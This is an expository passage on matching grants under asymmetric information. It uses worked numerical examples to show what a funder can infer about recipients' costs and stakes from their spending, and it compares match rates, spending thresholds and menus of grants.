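# Matching grants and private information: what a funder can learn by matching a recipient's spending

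## How a matching grant works and what the funder does not know

In a matching grant, a funder pays a recipient in proportion to the recipient's own spending on a stated purpose. Governments use matching grants to support health care, roads and welfare programmes run by lower levels of government. Foundations offer them to charities, and employers use them to add to their staff's donations.

Funders usually defend matching by saying that it shares the cost and encourages spending that would not otherwise occur. Matching also suits a funder that knows little, because the funder simply pays a proportion of whatever the bill turns out to be. If it gave fixed sums, it would have to estimate what the work costs in each place. It is harder to say whether the funder can also learn from the bill. A recipient's decision to put up its own money depends on things it knows and the funder does not, above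 all what the work costs and how large the risks are. Whether the funder can infer these things from that decision depends on the terms of the grant.

### The match rate and the price of the work

The match rate, m, is the number of dollars the funder adds to each dollar of the recipient's own money. Each dollar from the recipient then pays for 1 + m dollars of work, and the funder's share of the total is s = m/(1 + m). Equivalently, m = s/(1 − s). The funder's share is one half under a one-for-one match (m = 1), three quarters under a three-for-one match, and one fifth under a match of 25 cents on the dollar. The match rate and the funder's share are easy to confuse because a "50 percent match" can mean 50 cents on the dollar, which is a share of one third, or half of the total, which is a match rate of one.

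The funder's share, s, sets the price the recipient faces, because each dollar of work costs the recipient only 1 − s. Suppose a village can raise its river embankment for $100,000, and the protection is worth $60,000 to the village. Without a grant, the village does not build. A one-for-one match cuts its bill to $50,000, so it builds. Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes that the US federal government and the states finance jointly, works this way on a very large scale. According to the Congressional Research Service, as quoted by Health Systems Facts, there is no upper limit on what a state may receive. The US health department's annual notice, *Federal Financial Participation in State Assistance Expenditures* (HHS, 2025), lists the federal shares for the year starting October 2026. For the states, they range from 50 percent in California and several others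 to 77.32 percent in Mississippi, so a dollar of care costs California 50 cents and Mississippi about 23.

A block grant is a fixed sum that does not depend on what the recipient spends. If the village receives $50,000 with no conditions, the embankment still costs it $100,000 and is worth about $60,000 to it, so it will probably spend the money on something else. *The Stimulative Effects of Intergovernmental Grants* describes a consensus among theorists that a grant without a match changes the recipient's income but not relative prices, while a matching grant changes relative prices and so stimulates more spending per dollar of grant.

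A matching grant differs less from a block grant when the match has a limit. A closed-ended match stops at a stated amount, unlike an open-ended match, which continues however much the recipient spends. A recipient that has passed the limit pays for any further spending itself, so the match works like a block grant for that recipient. According to Tresch (2008), in *Public Sector Economics Chapter Summaries*, this is usually the case under the major closed-ended grants, because the receiving governments spend more on the item than the grant finances.

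Under a challenge grant, the funder pays a fixed sum once the recipient has raised a set amount of money or done a set amount of work. For example, the funder might pay $1,000 once the recipient has raised $3,000 elsewhere. A recipient that raises only $2,900 receives nothing from the funder, and one that raises more than $3,000 still receives only $1,000.

A tax credit refunds part of what the recipient has spent through its tax bill. It comes later than a match, and it is worth nothing to a recipient that owes no tax unless the government makes it refundable. Otherwise the two work the same way, since a refund at rate s leaves the recipient paying 1 − s for each dollar of work, as does a match at rate s/(1 − s). Yet subjects in Eckel and Grossman's (2003) *Rebate versus matching* contributed significantly more under a match than under a rebate. They made a series of decisions dividing a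 sum of money between themselves and charities of their choice, while the experimenters varied the sum, the net price of giving, and the form of the subsidy. These subjects were individuals giving to charity, and a company or a state with an accounts department may well recognize when a rebate and a match cost it the same. But the result is a problem for a funder that wants to infer what a recipient knows from its spending, because that inference assumes the recipient responds to the price and not to how the subsidy is presented.

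### Three things that only the recipient may know

The recipient's cost type, θ, is its cost of one unit of work, which the funder does not know. A village council that has talked to local contractors knows roughly what the embankment will cost, but a ministry in the capital does not. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, describes the same difficulty in a planned economy, where only the factories know what they can produce. They have a reason not to tell the planners, who will set easier targets if they underestimate the factories.

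The recipient's private stake, b, is what the work is worth to the recipient, including the losses it expects to avoid. The recipient also has a reason to misstate b. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) describes sellers who claim that their costs are high to raise the price, and beneficiaries of a joint project who claim that their benefits are low to reduce their own contribution. A grant applicant can claim both high costs and low benefits.

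The recipient may also know the chance that its project will fail or harm others. Insurers face the same problem, since customers often know better than the company how likely they are to claim. It is harder to predict which way a recipient will misstate risk than which way it will misstate costs. An applicant that needs approval for a dangerous project will understate the danger, while one that wants money for precautions will overstate it. The recipient's private stake also leaves out part of the risk. If the new embankment sends floodwater into the next village, the loss falls on people who are not paying for the work, and the builder's b includes that loss only to the extent that the builder expects to be sued or cares about its neighbours.

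A funder has practical uses for each of these facts. Treat the embankment as one unit of work, so that θ is $100,000. The village builds without help if b is at least θ, and it builds with help if b is at least (1 − s)θ. The grant therefore causes the work only when

(1 − s)θ ≤ b < θ.

A one-for-one match on a $100,000 embankment changes the village's decision only if the protection is worth between $50,000 and $100,000 to the village. If it is worth $120,000, the funder pays $50,000 for an embankment the village would have built anyway. Economists call the spending that would not have happened without the grant its additionality, which is zero here.

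The same numbers determine how large the grant must be. A village with a stake of $60,000 needs a share of only 40 percent, so the one-for-one match overpays by $10,000. A village with a stake of $45,000 needs 55 percent and will turn down the one-for-one offer, which may be a great loss to people downstream who would gladly have paid the extra $5,000. A funder that knew θ and b could offer each village the smallest share that works, but a funder without that information has to choose a rate that is too high for some villages and too low for others.

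Danger is a separate issue because it can affect whether the work should go ahead at all. The funder cannot infer from the village's willingness to pay $60,000 for the embankment whether it will hold.

### Hidden information, hidden action and false accounts

Arrow sorts the problems between an informed and an uninformed party into two types. Under hidden information, one party has observed something the other has not. Under hidden action, one party does something the other cannot see, such as working carefully or carelessly. The standard names for these problems, adverse selection and moral hazard, come from insurance, and Arrow thinks they really fit only special cases. Myerson (2007) uses the insurance names in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. He describes adverse selection as the problem of getting people to honestly share what they know, and moral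 hazard as the problem of getting them to act as the plan requires.

In the village, hidden information is the council's knowledge that the embankment could be built for $80,000. Hidden action is the crew's failure to compact the earth properly. Cost padding, which means incurring wasteful or self-serving expenses because the funder pays part of them, is also hidden action. If the council hires the mayor's cousin at twice the going wage, the receipts show a real expense, and under a one-for-one match the village pays only 50 cents of each wasted dollar.

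False reports of spending are a different problem from hidden information. Suppose the council repaves the market square and records the bill as spending on the embankment. An auditor with enough time could show that the accounts are false, because the spending left a trail, but no auditor can look up what flood protection is worth to the village. False reports are therefore easier to catch, in principle, than hidden information. However, they harm a matching grant beyond the money lost, because the funder uses the spending figure both to calculate the payment and to learn about θ and b.

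### How an uninformed party can learn

In screening, the uninformed party moves first and offers a menu, and each person's choice from it reveals something about that person. For example, an insurer that cannot tell careful drivers from reckless ones can offer full cover at a high premium and a cheaper policy with a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears. In Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's model, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains, high-risk customers buy full cover and low-risk customers accept the deductible, which is just large enough to deter high-risk customers from the cheaper policy. A funder could try to learn about recipients in the same way, by offering a menu of grants with different match rates.

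In signalling, the informed party moves first by doing something that others can see and that takes money or effort. In Michael Spence's example, employers cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. Spence assumed that more productive people acquire education more easily and, to isolate the effect of signalling, that education does not raise productivity. Under some conditions, only the more productive people then get degrees, and employers are right to pay degree holders more.

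In Spence's model, a degree works as a signal only if study is sufficiently harder for one type of worker than for the other. If everybody found study equally easy, everybody or nobody would have the degree. The signal's meaning also depends on what employers expect. The model has another equilibrium in which employers read nothing into education and pay everyone the average wage, so nobody has a reason to study. A recipient that volunteers its own money before the funder has offered any terms is also signalling, and the funder has to ask whether a worse recipient could have afforded to do the same.

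A scheme is incentive compatible if each type prefers the option meant for it to the options meant for others. Myerson uses the sale of a single object through a mediator to show how a reasonable-looking scheme can fail this test. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with equal odds, and each knows only their own value. The mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 and tells the truth gets $10 or $50 with equal chance, an average of $30. If the same seller claims a value of $80, the $20 buyer won't buy but the $100 buyer will pay $90, for an average of $45. The seller does better by lying, so the scheme is not incentive compatible.

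Myerson fixes this by making the lie less profitable. When one side reports that it is eager to trade and the other reports that it is reluctant, the mediator lets the sale go ahead only five times in six, at a price of $20 if the buyer is the reluctant one and $80 if the seller is. The eager seller then makes $33.33 on average whether he is honest or lies, so he gains nothing by lying. The prices cannot move further in favour of the eager side, because a seller who values the object at $80 will walk away from anything less. This limit is the participation constraint, which requires that each type do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. Because the mediator blocks some sales to keep both sides honest, one time in twelve the two fail to make a trade that would have benefited both.

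An information rent is the surplus that a scheme must leave to one type of participant so that it does not imitate another. Arrow works this out for a public utility, and a telephone company with invented prices also illustrates it. Light users would pay $10 for a small plan. Heavy users would pay $18 for the small plan and $40 for a large one. If the company charges $10 for the small plan and $40 for the large one, heavy users choose the small plan and gain $8. To sell them the large plan, the company must charge no more than $32 for it, and the $8 it gives up is the rent.

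The company can reduce the rent by making the small plan worse, which loses a little revenue from light users but makes the plan less tempting to heavy ones. Arrow shows that, starting from the plan that would be efficient for light users, a small enough cut always raises profit, whatever the proportions of the two groups. In a grant scheme, the low-cost recipient is like the heavy user because it can claim that its work is expensive and keep the difference. The funder will have to either pay it extra to report its costs truthfully or offer worse terms to recipients whose work really is expensive.

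The revelation principle reduces the number of schemes the funder has to compare. Any outcome that a scheme can reach can also be reached by one in which truthful reporting is best, provided the party running it can commit to its rules. Imagine a sealed-bid auction in which a collector who values a painting at $1,000 would bid $700. Now suppose a clerk asks each bidder for the true value and submits the bid that this bidder would have chosen. The same person wins at the same price, and nobody gains by lying, because the clerk already submits the best available bid for anyone who tells the truth. Researchers use such direct mechanisms to find the best attainable result, then look for a realistic scheme that achieves it. The Royal Swedish Academy stresses in its account of the 2007 prize that the mechanisms themselves are not descriptions of real institutions. For a matching grant, the principle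 implies that if the funder cannot learn the recipient's cost through any truthful scheme without paying a certain rent, it cannot do so through any match rate either.

The clerk must not tell the auctioneer about the $1,000, however, and a funder does both jobs. Once a report has shown that the embankment costs $80,000, the funder will be tempted to cut the grant, and a village that foresees this will not report $80,000. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, study a designer who cannot promise to ignore what it learns. In their framework, the design includes how much the designer learns, and the designer must still want to carry out the scheme after learning it. A funder that renews its grants every year is in a similar position, and it may do better under terms that leave it partly ignorant.

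The principle can also fail when lying is costly. *The revelation principle fails when the format of each agent's strategy is an action* (2020) credits this point to Andrew Kephart and Vincent Conitzer, who considered cases where truthful reports are free and false ones are not. A clerk who lies on everyone's behalf removes the cost of lying, which may have been what distinguished the types. Matching grants come close to this case, because a recipient that wants to appear expensive to fund must bear the cost of either spending real money or falsifying its accounts.

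## What spending reveals when every recipient gets the same match rate

The simplest matching scheme offers every recipient the same rate and lets each one decide how much to spend. Whether the funder can infer a recipient's cost type, θ, or private stake, b, from that decision depends on how strongly recipients respond to price. It also depends on whether the funder observes only the amount spent or also the work done.

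### Two recipients and one rate

In this invented example, total spending of x million dollars, including the grant, buys q = x/θ units of work. The work is worth b√q million dollars to the recipient and 4√q million dollars to the funder. Because of the square root, each additional unit is worth less than the one before, and four units are worth only twice as much as one.

Recipients A and B both have b = 4, so they care equally about the work. But θ is 1 for A and 4 for B, so B pays four times as much for each unit, perhaps because its site is hard to reach. The funder knows that A and B are equally likely, but not which one it is dealing with.

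Under an open-ended match with a funder's share of s, the recipient chooses x to maximise

b√(x/θ) − (1 − s)x,

and it stops when one more dollar of its own money would buy exactly one dollar of benefit. Solving for x gives

x = b² / [4θ(1 − s)²].

Without a grant, A spends $4 million on four units and B spends $1 million on a quarter of a unit. A's work is worth 8 to the funder and B's is worth 2. The funder's payoff is the value of the work to it minus the grant, so its average payoff without a grant is 5. The table gives the results for three match rates.

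| Match rate (m) | Funder's share (s) | A spends | B spends | Average value to funder | Average grant | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 9 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 1.875 | 5.625 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The best share for a single open-ended match is one third. The average payoff is 7.5t − 2.5t², where t = 1/(1 − s), and it peaks at t = 1.5. With a one-for-one match, the recipients do far more work, but the grants cost the funder as much as it gains from that extra work.

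When A and B are the only possibilities, the funder can tell them apart by their bills, since only A would spend $9 million. However, knowing which one it faces doesn't help the funder if it can offer only an open-ended match. For a recipient with stake b, the best share s satisfies 1/(1 − s) = 4/b + 1/2, where the 4 comes from the funder's own valuation and the recipient's cost does not appear. A funder that knew which recipient it faced would choose a share of one third for either.

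To benefit from the difference between A and B, the funder needs another kind of offer, such as a menu of two grants. Huber and Runkel (2003), in *Optimal Design of Intergovernmental Grants under Asymmetric Information*, reach a similar conclusion for a federation with two types of local government that differ in what public goods cost them. The central government wants to redistribute between them but cannot observe which is which. Closed-ended matching grants and block grants for a stated purpose can achieve the best outcome possible under these conditions, but open-ended matching grants and unconditional block grants cannot.

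### Why a large bill can mean low costs or high costs

In the example, the recipient with low costs spends more because of the square root, but this need not hold for other kinds of work. A more general assumption is that one more unit of work is worth a·q^(−1/ε) to the recipient. Here a measures the size of the stake, and ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which the quantity of work, q, rises when its price falls by 1 percent.

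The recipient does more work until the value of another unit equals the price it pays for that unit, (1 − s)θ. This gives

q = [a / ((1 − s)θ)]^ε,

and multiplying by θ gives total spending:

x = a^ε · (1 − s)^(−ε) · θ^(1−ε).

The worked example is the case where ε = 2 and a = b/2.

Cost appears in this formula with the exponent 1 − ε because a recipient with a higher cost buys fewer units but pays more for each. If ε is above 1, the fall in quantity is the larger effect, so recipients with low costs spend more. If ε is below 1, the higher price per unit is the larger effect, so recipients with low costs spend less. At ε = 1 the two effects cancel and spending is a/(1 − s), so the funder could calculate the stake exactly from the bill but would learn nothing about the cost.

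The next table compares a recipient whose cost is 1 with one whose cost is 4. The two recipients in each row have the same stake, which varies between rows so that the low-cost recipient always spends $4 million without a grant.

| Elasticity (ε) | Cost 1, no grant | Cost 4, no grant | Cost 1, funder's share 1/3 | Cost 4, funder's share 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
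| 1/2 | 4 | 8 | 4.9 | 9.8 |

A town that has to keep its water drinkable will buy about the same amount of treatment at almost any price, so its elasticity is low and a large bill suggests that treatment is expensive there. A town choosing how many parks to build may stop at one if land is expensive, so a large parks budget suggests that land is cheap. A funder that does not know how elastic demand is cannot tell whether the biggest spender has the highest costs or the lowest.

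### Estimating the elasticity by changing the match

The funder can find ε by varying the match rate. When the funder's share goes from zero to one third, the recipient's price falls to two thirds of its former level and total spending rises by a factor of 1.5^ε. A's spending goes from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25, so ε must be 2.

A convenient measure here is the recipient's own contribution, (1 − s)x. The same change multiplies it by 1.5^(ε−1), so it rises if ε is above 1 and falls if ε is below 1. A's own contribution rises from $4 million to $6 million. Epperson and Reif (2018), in *Matching Schemes and Public Goods*, a review of experiments mostly on charitable giving, use the same dividing line to separate matches that crowd in private money from matches that crowd it out. If the formula holds, a funder that sees recipients put in more of their own money after a match begins can conclude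 that the low-cost recipients are the bigger spenders.

Most of the experiments in the review point to an elasticity of at least 1. In a laboratory study by Davis and colleagues, a match of 50 cents on the dollar raised the total that charities received by about 62 percent among subjects who had $8 to divide. Epperson and Reif calculate an elasticity of 1.19 from this result. Other laboratory estimates in the review are 1.07 and 2.6. These differences matter a good deal for inferring costs, because under the formula a recipient with four times the cost of another would spend about 9 percent less at an elasticity of 1.07 and about 89 percent less at 2.6.

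Fundraising by post fits the formula less well. Karlan and List wrote to previous donors of a non-profit and offered to match each dollar given with one, two or three dollars. Across the three rates, donors' own giving per letter was 19 percent higher than without a match, but it did not differ significantly between rates. If a one-for-one match had produced that 19 percent by lowering the price of giving, a three-for-one match, which halves the price again, should have raised giving by about 42 percent over no match.

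Donors may treat the offer of a match as a sign that the charity deserves support, an explanation that Epperson and Reif take from Huck and Rasul. Some experimenters have tested this by also mentioning a major donor in the letters that offer no match. In two such comparisons the match no longer had a significant effect on donors' own giving, though Adena and Huck still found an increase of about 2.4 percent. A funder that compares spending before and after it introduces a match may therefore mistake the effect of its endorsement for a response to price. Comparing two positive match rates would avoid much of this problem, since both carry the endorsement.

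People may also respond differently to a match than to a change in what the work costs. Hungerman and Wilhelm, in *Impure Impact Giving*, model donors who distinguish between the money they give and the match it brings in. These donors' response to a match combines an ordinary price effect with the strength of their "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving itself, so the response alone cannot reveal their preferences. The funder wants to use ε to predict how spending varies with θ. If warm glow pushes the measured elasticity to the other side of 1, the funder will mistake low-cost recipients for high-cost ones and vice versa.

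Elasticity may also vary from person to person. In a mailing by Eckel and Grossman, regular contributors who were members of the organisation became less likely to give when the letter offered a match, but other people who received the letter did not. Where elasticities differ, two recipients with the same stake and the same cost can spend different amounts.

### A recipient with high costs and a high stake

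Even a funder that knows ε exactly has a problem that no change in the match rate can solve. Taking logarithms of the spending formula gives

log x = ε·log a + (1 − ε)·log θ − ε·log(1 − s).

The funder can identify ε from the last term by varying s. The first two terms do not change with s, so the funder learns only their sum. A recipient with a bigger stake and a higher cost can produce the same sum as one with a smaller stake and a lower cost.

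Recipient C shows how much this can matter. It has b = 8 and θ = 4, so its costs are as high as B's, but it has twice as much at stake as either A or B. Without a grant C spends $4 million, exactly as A does. With a funder's share of one third it spends $9 million, again exactly as A does. The reason becomes clear when each recipient's benefit is written in terms of money spent:

b√(x/θ) = (b/√θ)·√x.

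The ratio b/√θ is 4 for both A (4/1) and C (8/2), so each gets a benefit of 4√x from spending x. They therefore rank every combination of spending and grant in the same order, and they are equally well off if they refuse the grant.

So no scheme based on spending alone can separate A from C. Whatever limit, bonus or menu the funder designs, any offer that C prefers to A's option is one that A prefers too. Asking them to report their types doesn't help, because a payment that makes it worthwhile for C to report honestly also makes it worthwhile for A to claim to be C. At best, the funder can make both of them indifferent between two offers and hope that they choose different ones.

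C's work is worth much less to the funder than A's. C's $4 million buys one unit instead of four, producing a value of 4 instead of 8, and C's work is still worth half as much as A's whenever the two spend the same amount. With a share of one third, the funder's payoff rises from 8 to 9 for A but falls from 4 to 3 for C, because C's extra work is worth only 2 and the grant costs 3. The best open-ended match rate for C is zero.

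If A and C were equally likely, the best single share would be one fifth, with an average payoff of 6.25. A funder that could tell them apart would give A a share of one third and C nothing, for an average payoff of 6.5. The loss of 0.25 is modest, but the funder cannot detect it from its spending data, because A and C look the same there every year.

A recipient with A's low cost but half of A's stake (b = 2, θ = 1) would spend $1 million without a grant, just like B. A funder that sees low spending may conclude that the work is expensive and the recipient needs help, when the recipient cares little about the work.

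### What the funder gains by counting the work

The funder can tell cost and stake apart if it observes output as well as spending. A has completed four units for $4 million, and C has completed one for the same amount. Dividing spending by output gives θ = 1 for A and θ = 4 for C. The spending formula, b = 2(1 − s)√(θx), then gives a stake of 4 for A and 8 for C. Independent evidence about the stake also works. If the funder can learn from a flood insurer's records what the property behind an embankment is worth, it can put that figure into the formula and solve for the cost, unless ε is 1.

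Recipients may behave differently once they know that the funder uses output to set its terms. If the funder gave more to expensive recipients, A might try to pass for C by doing one unit of work and wasting the other $3 million. A would lose three units that are worth $4 million to it, so it would do this only for a large enough reward. The deception would be much more attractive if A could keep the $3 million and falsely report spending it on the work. C cannot pass for A without spending $16 million, its cost for four units.

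All this requires units of work that the funder can count and that are of comparable quality. Metres of embankment of a stated height come close to meeting this requirement. Units of advice, research or care are harder to count, and funders often rely on receipts in these cases instead.

### Matching compared with a subsidy per unit

A funder that can count units can instead pay a fixed sum for each one. Economists have long recommended such subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders. Suppose, more simply than in the worked example, that each unit of work spares the neighbours $0.5 million in damage, whoever does it. If the funder pays $0.5 million per unit, a recipient faces a price of θ − 0.5. It will keep working as long as its own benefit from another unit plus the neighbours' benefit covers the full cost, which is the right amount from everyone's point of view. The funder needs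 to know the neighbours' benefit, but not θ or b.

A match at share s pays sθ per unit to a recipient whose unit cost is θ, so it pays more to recipients with higher costs. With a share of one half, A receives $0.5 million per unit, which happens to be the right amount, but B receives $2 million per unit for work worth $0.5 million to the neighbours. To pay B the right amount, the funder would have to reduce its share to 0.5/θ, or one eighth, which requires knowing θ.

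Matching is the better option when the benefit to outsiders grows in proportion to the recipient's own benefit, rather than being a fixed sum per unit. In the worked example, the funder values the work of A and B as much as they do. A one-for-one match then leads both to do the amount of work that maximises the total benefit to recipient and funder, minus the cost of the work, even though their costs differ. In general, the match rate should equal the ratio of outside benefit to own benefit. For C this ratio is one half, so C should get 50 cents for each dollar C spends. The funder can set this rate without knowing the recipient's costs, but it has to know how its own valuation of the work compares with the recipient's.

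Neither rule minimises what the funder pays. If the funder treats its grants as a loss, a subsidy equal to the whole outside benefit leaves it with no net gain, and the one-for-one match in the worked example left it no better off than making no grant. To keep some of the gain, the funder again needs information about its recipients.

*Matching Requirements*, a reference article on American federalism, reports that Congress and federal agencies mostly do not base their matching requirements on an analysis of external and internal benefits. It gives community development and law as areas where recipients benefit a great deal themselves, yet federal grants have required little or no money from them. It adds that recipients often spend far more than formally required. If they have passed the limit of a closed-ended match, a funder that applied the spending formula with the official share would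 overestimate how much the grant had influenced their spending.

A funder may also have good reason to pay more where costs are higher. *Earmarked Grants and Accountability in Government* (2009) treats matching as insurance for local authorities against rising costs. A central government could instead increase a block grant whenever an authority got into difficulty, but authorities would learn that overspending brings larger grants. A match sets the terms of the help in advance. A funder with this aim intends the extra payment to B, at least if B's costs are high because its site is remote and not because it is poorly managed. The funder cannot tell from the bill alone which of these is the cause.

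### Contributions in a laboratory, where the stakes are known

Everything so far assumes that recipients spend what is best for themselves. Economists can check how closely contributions follow private stakes in a laboratory, where they assign the stakes themselves. They promise each subject a payment that depends on how much of a shared good the group provides. The size of this payment is the subject's "induced value", the counterpart of b.

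Kotani, Messer and Schulze (2010), in *Matching Grants and Charitable Giving*, used this method to test a general form of matching grant that they call the proportional contribution mechanism. They varied the match and gave subjects neutral instructions that mentioned no environmental or charitable cause. Free-riding was a dominant strategy, so a subject interested only in money would do best by contributing nothing, whatever the others did.

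Free-riding can remain dominant under a match. Suppose, using numbers not taken from the experiment, that each dollar in the common fund returns 30 cents to every member of the group. With a one-for-one match, a subject who contributes a dollar adds two dollars to the fund and gets 60 cents back. If the return per dollar rises to 40 cents, the subject gets back 80 cents and still loses by contributing. A selfish subject would give zero either way, so the funder could not tell from the contribution whether the return was 30 or 40 cents.

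In the experiment by Kotani and colleagues, however, subjects contributed more when the match was higher and when the induced value was higher. They call this partial demand revelation, because contributions carried some information about how much the good was worth to the subjects, when in theory they should have carried none. This supports the idea that a funder can learn about stakes from voluntary contributions. It gives weaker support for calculating an individual's stake from the amount given, since a positive correlation across subjects is compatible with large errors about any one of them. The experiment also does not address the confusion between A and C, which arises when stakes and costs vary together.

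In *The Nature of Voluntary Public Good Contributions*, an earlier version of the work, Kotani, Messer and Schulze (2009) explain the extra giving with a "helping hand" hypothesis. On this view, people get some satisfaction from acting responsibly when they see that the rules will not produce enough of the shared good. When the rules give everyone the right incentive, people stop helping and concentrate on their own payoffs. The experimental results fitted this pattern. If the hypothesis is right, a funder that improves the terms of its grant should not expect the relation between stakes and contributions to stay the same.

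The grant that raises the most money may also be a poor one to learn from. In the experiment reported in *Matching Contributions and the Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, subjects contributed more under a lump-sum match than under one-to-one matching or no match, and contributions within a group were also closer together. A funder trying to infer differences in stakes from differences in contributions may learn less when everyone gives a similar amount.

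## Menus of grants that separate low-cost from high-cost recipients

In the worked example, A's unit cost is 1 and B's is 4. With an open-ended match, the funder gains nothing from knowing which of them it faces. A menu of grants lets the funder use the difference in cost by tying each grant to a stated amount of spending and letting each recipient pick the grant it likes best. But A can easily meet any condition that B can meet, so A may take a grant meant for B.

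### Building the menu

Total spending of x million dollars is worth 4√x to A and 2√x to B, and the funder values each recipient's work as much as the recipient does. Without a grant, A spends $4 million and has a net benefit of 4, while B spends $1 million and has a net benefit of 1. Neither will accept a grant that lowers its net benefit below this level.

Suppose first that the funder knows which recipient is which. Spending of $x million by A is worth $8√x million to A and the funder together, and the last dollar spent adds exactly a dollar of benefit when x is 16. A's own benefit then only equals its spending, so A needs a grant of $4 million to be as well off as before. The funder gets work worth $16 million for that $4 million. The same calculation for B gives spending of $4 million, a grant of $1 million, and work worth $4 million to the funder. The funder's average payoff is $7.5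 million, compared with $5.625 million under the best single match rate.

A funder that cannot tell the recipients apart might publish both offers: $4 million for anyone who spends at least $16 million, and $1 million for anyone who spends at least $4 million. B takes the $1 million and spends $4 million, as the funder hoped. But A also takes the $1 million, because its net benefit is then 5, compared with 4 under the large grant. A would have spent $4 million anyway, so the grant doesn't change its spending. The funder's payoff is 7 from A and 3 from B, for an average of 5, the same as if it made no grants.

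The funder can fix the scheme by raising the large grant to $5 million, so that A has no reason to prefer the small one, or by withdrawing the small grant, in which case B goes back to spending $1 million. Either change brings the average payoff to 7, but the funder can do better by reducing the small grant instead.

Let the small grant be g and the spending it requires be x. B accepts only if g makes up for spending more than B would like, which requires g = (√x − 1)². As long as x is no more than 4, A can collect g without changing its plans, so the funder has to add g to the large grant as well. The average payoff is then

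½(12 − g) + ½(2√x − g),

which is highest when √x = 1.5. The best menu of two spending thresholds therefore pays $0.25 million for spending at least $2.25 million and $4.25 million for spending at least $16 million. The table shows what each recipient gets from each option.

| Option | A's net benefit | B's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 for spending at least 2.25 | 4.25 | 1 |
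| 4.25 for spending at least 16 | 4.25 | −3.75 |

A is indifferent between the two grants, and B is indifferent between the small grant and no grant, so a few extra dollars would settle both choices. The funder's payoff is 11.75 from A and 2.75 from B, or 7.25 on average.

Because the funder can't tell A from B, it does 0.25 worse than it would with full information. Half of the loss is A's information rent, since A receives $0.25 million more than it needs to do the work. The other half comes from B, which spends $2.25 million instead of $4 million and completes 0.56 units of work instead of one. The funder limits B's work to make the small grant less attractive to A, as the telephone company did with its small plan.

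### Why a threshold costs less than a match

Most of the improvement over a single match rate comes from the threshold, not from offering two grants. A single offer of $4 million for spending at least $16 million already gives the funder an average payoff of 7. A one-for-one match also gets A to spend $16 million, but it costs the funder $8 million. Under the match, A decides dollar by dollar, and it spends the sixteenth million only if the work is worth the half million it has to contribute. Under the threshold, A compares spending $16 million with the grant to getting no grant. A gains enough from the first few million to accept a loss on the last few, so the funder can get the same spending with a smaller grant.

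A's rent arises because it can take the small grant and still spend $4 million. If the funder also required anyone taking the small grant to spend no more than $2.25 million, A would get a net benefit of only 4 from that option, the same as with no grant. The funder could then cut the large grant back to $4 million and get an average payoff of 7.375, the highest possible in this example with any menu based on spending. But the ceiling would forbid useful work, and A could get around it by charging the other $1.75 million to a different account.

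The menu cannot separate A from C, the high-cost recipient that ranks the options in the same order as A. C would take the large grant, and the funder's payoff from C would fall from 4 to 3.75.

### Grants for places where services are expensive

The funder in the worked example wants more work done. A central government may instead want to compensate places where public services cost more. *Optimal Design of Intergovernmental Grants under Asymmetric Information* studies this problem. In that model, as *Earmarked Grants and Accountability in Government* explains, the central government observes neither the local cost of a public service nor the quantity that a local government provides, so it can base its grants only on spending.

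An invented example shows why closed-ended matches and fixed grants for a stated purpose work better than open-ended matches or unconditional grants when demand is inelastic. Two towns treat their water. The low-cost town spends $4 million a year, and the high-cost town spends $8 million for half as much treatment. These are the towns' own choices under the formula in the previous section, with an elasticity of one half. The centre wants to make the high-cost town $2 million better off but cannot tell which town has the high costs.

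Both towns would claim to have high costs if the block grant were unconditional. Suppose instead that the centre pays $2 million to any town that spends at least $8 million on water treatment. The high-cost town already does, so it gains the full $2 million. The low-cost town would have to spend another $4 million on treatment worth only $2 million to it, so it would gain nothing by applying, even with the grant.

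A closed-ended match combined with a fixed charge can produce the same result. Say the centre pays three quarters of the first $8 million of spending, and a town must pay $4 million to join the scheme. The high-cost town receives $6 million and is $2 million better off after the charge. It has no reason to spend more than $8 million, because the match stops there. The low-cost town could join and double its spending, but would only break even.

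Without the limit, the high-cost town would buy more treatment because of the lower price. The cheapest open-ended match that makes it $2 million better off without attracting the low-cost town pays about 44 percent of spending and charges $2 million to join. The high-cost town then spends $10.7 million. After the charge, the scheme costs the centre $2.67 million, which is $0.67 million more than the town gains, because the town values some of the extra treatment at less than it costs.

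Even a grant with a fixed threshold becomes wasteful if the centre wants to give more. The low-cost town would take any grant above $2 million that required $8 million of spending, so the centre has to raise the threshold. If it requires $10 million of spending, it can pay up to $3.6 million without attracting the low-cost town. But that grant is worth only $3.2 million to the high-cost town, which has to buy more treatment than it wants. The centre separates these towns by pushing the high-cost town's spending up, while the menu for A and B held B's spending down. A funder that misjudged the elasticity of demand could therefore set conditions that push spending in the wrong direction.

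*Earmarked Grants and Accountability in Government* gives the example of a grant for local job training, which mostly attracts districts with high unemployment, so the centre can reach them without measuring each district's needs. The paper also questions whether local governments always know more than the centre, which could often collect the same information about costs if it wanted to. In Denmark, the two levels of government cooperate so closely that they may have the same information.

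Local wealth can also make spending a misleading guide to need, because rich places spend more on most services whatever those services cost. According to the paper, spending should therefore be a better guide where local incomes are similar, or where the centre already gives poorer places general grants to narrow the gap.

Barbaro (2022) observes in *Price-shifting fungibility* that most grants between governments are closed-ended or fixed sums for a stated purpose. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because Barbaro lists other reasons for a central government to prefer such grants, including lower cost and the chance to claim political credit. The central government may also need some or all of the states to consent to a grant programme, which can rule out the optimal design. In the water example, the low-cost town would have good reason to vote against a scheme that its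 taxes help to pay for.

### Conditions on taxes and debt

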